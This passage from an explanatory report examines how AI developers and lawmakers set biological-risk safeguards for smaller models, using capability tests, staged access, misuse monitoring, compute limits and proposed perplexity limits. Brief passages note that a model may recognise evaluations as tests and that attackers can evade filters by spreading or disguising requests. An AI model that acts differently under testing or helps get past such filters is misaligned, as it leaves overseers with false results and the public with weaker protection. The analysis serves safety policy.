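Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. Suppose a score of 60% on some benchmark indicates danger, and the developer requires safeguards for models that score 50% or more. A model that scores 48% would pass without them. Reasoning mode added about 13 points to the smaller Qwen 3 model's score in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, and the same gain would take this model to 61%. A 20-point margin would require safeguards at 40% and so cover this model, but it would also burden many harmless models with safeguards. A margin that also allowed for several years of new tools would have to be even wider.

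Developers can also repeat their tests when tools or methods improve. More rounds give testers more chances to see rare abilities and fill gaps in coverage. But each round takes time from a small number of specialists, and results become harder to compare as the tests change. Repeating a test also does not help if the model recognises it as a test every time. If an open-weight model gives a worrying result after release, the developer can warn people but cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

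### Staged access and monitoring

With staged access, a developer releases a model to a small group of users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a limited preview for trusted partners, which began in June at the request of the US government. OpenAI planned to make the models generally available within weeks. It also offers the life-science model GPT-Rosalind-6 through what it calls "trust-based access".

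A preview for trusted partners can reveal problems that occur in ordinary work, but those partners have little reason to look for ways to cause harm. A small group may also miss behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio notes that developers may switch off filters for trusted users, so the model's own refusals remain important. An open-weight developer can widen access in stages by first running the model on its own servers, but this protection ends when it publishes the parameters.

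Monitoring continues after release. At the High threshold, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated help with different steps, so it worries more about persistent attempts than about a single harmful answer. It relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to slow attackers down.

The arithmetic of rare events helps the defender here. If a filter catches only 20% of harmful requests, and each request is independent, the chance of catching at least one in 20 is

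1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%.

The filter has only a 20% chance of catching an attacker who makes a single request. An attacker who spreads requests across many accounts could be harder to identify, and one who disguises them well may evade the filter every time. More capable agents could also make detection less likely if one long task replaces 20 separate questions. A filter that catches more harmful requests will usually block more legitimate research too.

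None of this works when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because the developer never sees the requests. The developer therefore has to find the model's dangerous abilities before release or leave a wide enough safety margin for the ones it misses.

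## How developers and lawmakers have drawn the line

Tests before release leave gaps, but developers still have to choose safeguards for each model, and lawmakers have to decide which models their rules cover. Between May 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI extended their stronger biological safeguards from their largest models to their smallest. In the decisions below, no company said it had proved that a model crossed the threshold. Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute.

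### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025, with the stronger ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 and the ordinary ASL-2 protections for Sonnet 4. ASL-2 consists mainly of training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its parameters against opportunistic theft. In the planning trial with human participants, Opus 4 had come close to the maximum uplift Anthropic considered acceptable, while Sonnet 4 had stayed well below it.

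Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but its policy at the time required them unless it could rule out the need. Anthropic also wanted to practise running the protections before they became essential, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. It had considered applying them to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but decided against it.

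ASL-3 also covers theft of a model's parameters, which is harder to prevent for small models. One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that copying a large model takes long enough for someone to notice. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. If the limit were 1 gigabyte an hour, copying the larger model would take almost six days, while copying the smaller one would take 14 hours.

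In August 2025, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. That month it also concluded that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was below High, even after the retraining described earlier.

OpenAI had more to lose by being cautious with gpt-oss than with a closed model. A company can loosen the filters around a closed model if they prove unnecessary, but it cannot keep filters on an open-weight model, so treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it.

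### Claude Haiku 4.5

In October 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Haiku 4.5 did not need the ASL-3 protections it had applied to its two previous releases, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Because Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class, Anthropic ran only the tests it needed to rule out ASL-3. These were all automated, with no human uplift trial or questioning by experts. Anthropic also skipped the government tests that some earlier models had gone through before release, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model.

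Within those limits, Anthropic tried hard to find the model's best performance. It tested several versions, including helpful-only ones, and reported the scores of the version that did best on most tests. It compared these scores with those of Sonnet 4, which it had already released under ASL-2.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (fixing laboratory protocols) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
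| SeqQA (working with sequences) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| FigQA (reading figures) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The first four tests are parts of LAB-Bench, which Anthropic counted as one evaluation. On another evaluation, which concerns screening DNA orders, Haiku 4.5 did about as well as Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that Haiku 4.5 was clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of the five evaluations. "Clearly" seems too strong for the Virology Capabilities Test, where a gap of 4 points on a few hundred questions could be due to chance.

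The two long virology tasks gave the most puzzling results. Each has two parts, designing a sequence and designing a protocol. In every case Anthropic reports, the overall score is almost exactly the product of the two parts' scores.

| Model and task | Sequence part | Protocol part | Product | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, task 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Sonnet 4, task 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
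| Opus 4.1, task 1 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Haiku 4.5, task 2 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 4, task 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Haiku 4.5's low score on task 2 is therefore due entirely to the sequence part. On the protocol part, the small model did at least as well as the larger models on both tasks, though the differences are too small to mean much. Anthropic took the poor sequence score as a sign that Haiku 4.5 was not robustly capable of sequence design, and the evidence supports that. But a score of 0.17 could understate how much the model would help someone who needed only the protocol part.

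Anthropic argued that Haiku 4.5 qualified for ASL-2 because it performed about as well on automated tests as Sonnet 4, which was far enough below the threshold to qualify. The comparison holds on average, despite the mixed scores. The judgment about Sonnet 4 relies partly on the planning trial, which had only 8 to 10 people in each group. Nobody checked whether novices would get as much help from Haiku 4.5 as from Sonnet 4, and the human trials show that a model's own score is a poor guide to how well people do with it.

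Under ASL-2, safety also depends heavily on the model's refusals. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 occasionally answered harmful questions about biological weapons with high-level information, while its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, refused outright. Anthropic judged these answers far too general to help anyone cause harm. In longer conversations, Haiku 4.5 was more cautious than Haiku 3.5 and failed at most 5% of the time in any category, compared with up to 25% for the older model.

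Anthropic had good grounds for concluding that Haiku 4.5 added little danger beyond a model already on sale, but weaker grounds for concluding that it was well below the threshold, because the company did not measure uplift directly. If a developer repeatedly clears small models because each is only slightly more capable than the last, ten releases could also add up to a large increase in capability without any single release looking alarming.

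### Stronger safeguards reach the small models

A year later, Anthropic made the opposite decision about the next Haiku model, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it treats the model as meeting CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic again used only automated tests because the model was not at the frontier. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or outscored Claude Sonnet 5 but scored below Claude Opus 5.

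Automated tests are a better basis for this decision than for the one in 2025 because a mistake would do less harm. If the tests overstated Haiku 5.5's ability, some users would face unnecessary filters, but if they understated Haiku 4.5's ability, Anthropic would have released a dangerous model with too little protection.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model than Opus 5.5, also counts as CB-1. It scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to that threshold. But Anthropic thinks it is well below Opus 5.5 at the work needed to develop novel weapons, partly because it struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. The gap between the two models therefore depends on the threat, which a single ranking by size or general ability would not show.

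Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because the more capable Opus 5.5 was below it. It used similar reasoning for Haiku 5.5. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that the smaller model has no relevant strength that the larger one lacks. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design anything, so the exception probably matters little here, but it shows why a developer should check a small model's individual abilities.

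OpenAI extended its High rating to faster and cheaper models in the spring and summer of 2026. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported the first High rating in biology for one of the company's Instant models, which answer with little reasoning. GPT-5.5 Instant beat the average virologist on virology troubleshooting but scored below the expert baselines on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. On the tacit-knowledge set, it beat the experts' score of 80% only if refusals counted as correct.

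In July, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High. OpenAI said it had never before given this rating to the smaller, faster models in a family, in biology or any other category. The family passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High, though two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI called the rating precautionary and said further laboratory trials might change it.

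The three models' scores did not always follow their prices. Sol, the flagship, scored highest on virology troubleshooting, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but Terra, the middle model, scored highest on tacit knowledge, with 84.1% when refusals count as correct.

Outside tests give less information about the smaller models. SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of Sol and one without refusals, but OpenAI reports no such assessment for Terra or Luna. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it had important weaknesses in judgement and communication.

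OpenAI also ran three tests related to Critical, its threshold for experts and novel threats, and none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the indicative level on any of them. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble. The score is the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results, and OpenAI set the indicative level at 0.600. Sol scored 0.529, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528. A simple method based on an existing protein model scored 0.288.

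OpenAI chose these levels with the help of outside experts, and they are provisional. In another of the three tests, the model must pick the one working protein design out of five. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the indicative level is 30%. OpenAI reasons that errors compound over the many steps of a biology project, so a model's capabilities are most likely to shift substantially once its success rate at each step passes a relatively high level.

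Models with the same rating can have different safeguards, so a developer can place a small model above a threshold without treating it exactly like the flagship. OpenAI says it adapted its safeguards to each model's abilities. It serves Sol and Terra with extra classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it.

| Model | Date | Decision | Main reason |
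|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 | Anthropic could not rule out the need |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 | Lower capability than Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Below High | Results after retraining |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | Automated scores similar to Sonnet 4's |
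| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | High | Mixed results on four tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | Precaution, after three of four tests passed the indicative level |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1, below CB-2 | As capable as models already treated as CB-1, or close to them |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Automated scores similar to or above Sonnet 5's |

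### Precaution and proof

The ratings in the table are decisions about safeguards and are weaker evidence of what a model can do. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold would require evidence that it gives the people described in the threshold the specified level of help. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold for known weapons. The company still treats its recent models, including the small ones, as if they had passed it.

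Developers can more easily argue that a model is below a threshold than show that it has crossed one, because they only have to point to one stage of a weapons project where the model seems weak. Showing that the model can help a novice through the whole project would require evidence about every stage, and developers cannot ethically test the project from beginning to end.

Suppose a project has ten stages and a model can really help with all of them. A separate test for each stage detects this ability 90% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. The chance that all ten tests detect it is

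0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

A developer that clears a model if any test shows a weakness would clear this dangerous model 65% of the time. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of a false alarm on each test, a developer that instead adds safeguards after any alarm would add them to the harmless model 65% of the time. The better rule depends on which mistake does more damage, and wrongly clearing a dangerous open-weight model is permanent.

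A model's weakness at one stage can still be a good reason to clear it. If the stage is essential and the user has no other way to complete it, the model's help with the other nine stages is not enough to produce a weapon. The argument fails if the user can get help from an expert, a specialised tool or another model, or if the test missed an ability that more elicitation would have revealed.

Anthropic applies CB-1 safeguards even to models that may not have crossed that threshold. It bases its conclusion that models have not crossed the CB-2 threshold on specific weaknesses that experts found. Opus 5.5, for example, struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a rare specialist, but they are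 less reassuring about a team that already has some expertise and can catch the errors.

Anthropic also gives Opus 5.5, but not Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, broader biology safeguards than CB-1 requires. These restrict some research that could be used for harm as well as good. In practice, Anthropic has drawn a third line between CB-1 and CB-2.

Intermediate warning levels could make such a line explicit. A developer could commit in advance to stronger safeguards if, for example, a model cut the time novices needed for a harmless laboratory task by a stated amount, or if experts had to correct its work fewer than a stated number of times. A developer could measure these results, though they would not prove that a model could help make a weapon. Someone would still have to choose the numbers, and a badly chosen one could restrict useful research for little gain in safety.

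### Compute limits in law

Laws often start from the amount of computing used to train a model, which is easier to check than what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

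California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

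The introduction's example, a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Where the 7-billion-parameter model falls |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | About 16 times below |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | About 160 times below |
| Revoked US order, general models | 10^26 | About 160 times below |
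| Revoked US order, biological-sequence models | 10^23 | About 6 times above, but not covered if trained mainly on ordinary text |

A developer could reach the EU limit by training the 7-billion-parameter model on about 240 trillion tokens, or by keeping the 15 trillion tokens and enlarging the model to about 111 billion parameters.

The biological limit covered a much smaller range of models. A protein model with 3 billion parameters would need about 5.6 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Most specialised biological models use far less compute, though the largest exceed the limit.

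### Compute as a first filter

A regulator can use a compute limit as a first filter to choose which models need closer examination, without deciding that those models are dangerous. The limit spares universities and small companies from expensive tests of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Developers can also calculate in advance whether a planned model will cross it. If a harmless model crosses the limit, the main drawback is an unnecessary assessment.

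Under the EU law, a developer can argue that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider the model's number of parameters, the quality of its training data and its performance on benchmarks. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

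A limit on training compute can miss dangerous models. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments had based their rules largely on the assumption that models improve through larger pretraining runs. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer before answering. The compute used for this reasoning does not count towards a training limit, so a model can stay below the limit and still become more useful when users let it reason for longer.

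Two models from Shanghai AI Lab's tests show how far compute and ability can diverge. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained the Qwen 3 models on about 36 trillion. The rule of thumb gives

Llama 3.1: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Qwen 3: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The larger model is above the EU limit and the smaller one is well below it. The smaller model scored 57.6% on GPQA Diamond with its reasoning mode on, and the larger one scored 54.4%. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the two models performed about equally on this test, even though the larger one used 21 times as much training compute.

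Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit over time. In experiments, Patel and Han found that the compute needed for the same performance fell 44-fold between 2019 and 2025. If large models improved by the same factor, an ability that once required 10^26 FLOP would require about 2.3 × 10^24, which is below both current limits. Patel and Han tested tiny models, so the factor for large models could be quite different. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If his figure covers every stage of training, those models fall below California's limit.

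Lawmakers could lower the compute limits to keep up, but the limits would then cover more and more harmless models. Retraining that uses little compute would still be difficult to catch at any limit. Davidson and colleagues found that training that greatly improves a model on a particular task typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, so it barely changes the total. It is therefore sensible to require tests of the models trained with the most compute, and to use other signals, such as benchmark scores and specialised training data, to find smaller models that also need testing.

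### The proposal to use perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed another measure that could be used to set limits on AI. In November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing models by their perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. The logarithm of perplexity is the prediction loss from the scaling studies. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training text and methods, because a model that learns more from the same computation predicts text better.

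Pachocki wanted developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to current methods of reading a model's chain of thought. He expected further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. The proposal was about the pace of AI progress in general, so it did not include a biological-risk threshold.

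The first difficulty is comparing companies' figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 25%. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens, its average per token is half that, or about 0.69. The second model would fall within Pachocki's window even though both predict the word equally well.

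Developers could remove this difference by measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of text. Each company now uses its own set, and Cotra and colleagues note that OpenAI's is a fixed sample of the company's code. A shared sample of ordinary text would make the companies' figures easier to compare, but it would still contain little about the laboratory skills that matter for biological risk.

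In Anthropic's reply on 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published the company's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, summarises three drawbacks he saw in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by adjusting the training or the format of the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

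Anthropic also objected that companies could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Instead of the limit, Anthropic proposed combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. None of these would measure biological uplift directly either.

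The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought a perplexity limit would be useful but less so than other ways to slow development. The group's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that developers could game the limit, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly wherever that letter appeared, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is. The group still considers perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

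Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems, including that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is only loosely connected to tests that developers can act on. A perplexity limit set just beyond the best current models would also rarely apply to smaller models, which usually predict text less well than the flagship. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have now placed Haiku 5.5 and all three GPT-5.6 models under their stronger biological safeguards. The limit could slow the most advanced models without affecting decisions about which small models need those safeguards.

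### If-then rules for biological tools

Governments could also set rules by capability, as companies do. For biological AI models, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) propose an "if-then" framework in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The framework identifies hazardous capabilities, sets a risk threshold for each and links the thresholds to policy responses, so that policymakers already know what to do if a tool reaches one. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way, and that current rules cannot respond to a dangerous new capability in near real time.

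Participants in an earlier workshop supported this approach, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. They wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable indicators, and they wanted institutions to work together to measure AI's effect on biosecurity. A modular framework would let governments revise one threshold without rewriting the rest.

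Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral proteins. A compute limit treats the two versions alike, whereas a capability rule could require restricted access only for models whose predictions about viral proteins exceed a set level of accuracy. At the largest size, the model trained with viral proteins might then need restrictions while the one trained without them did not.

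Such a rule would need a test that reflects real danger, and no such test yet exists for these predictions. It would also have to account for further training, which can restore what filtering removed. For an open-weight model, the government would therefore have to apply the threshold both to the model's score at release and to what it could do after retraining.
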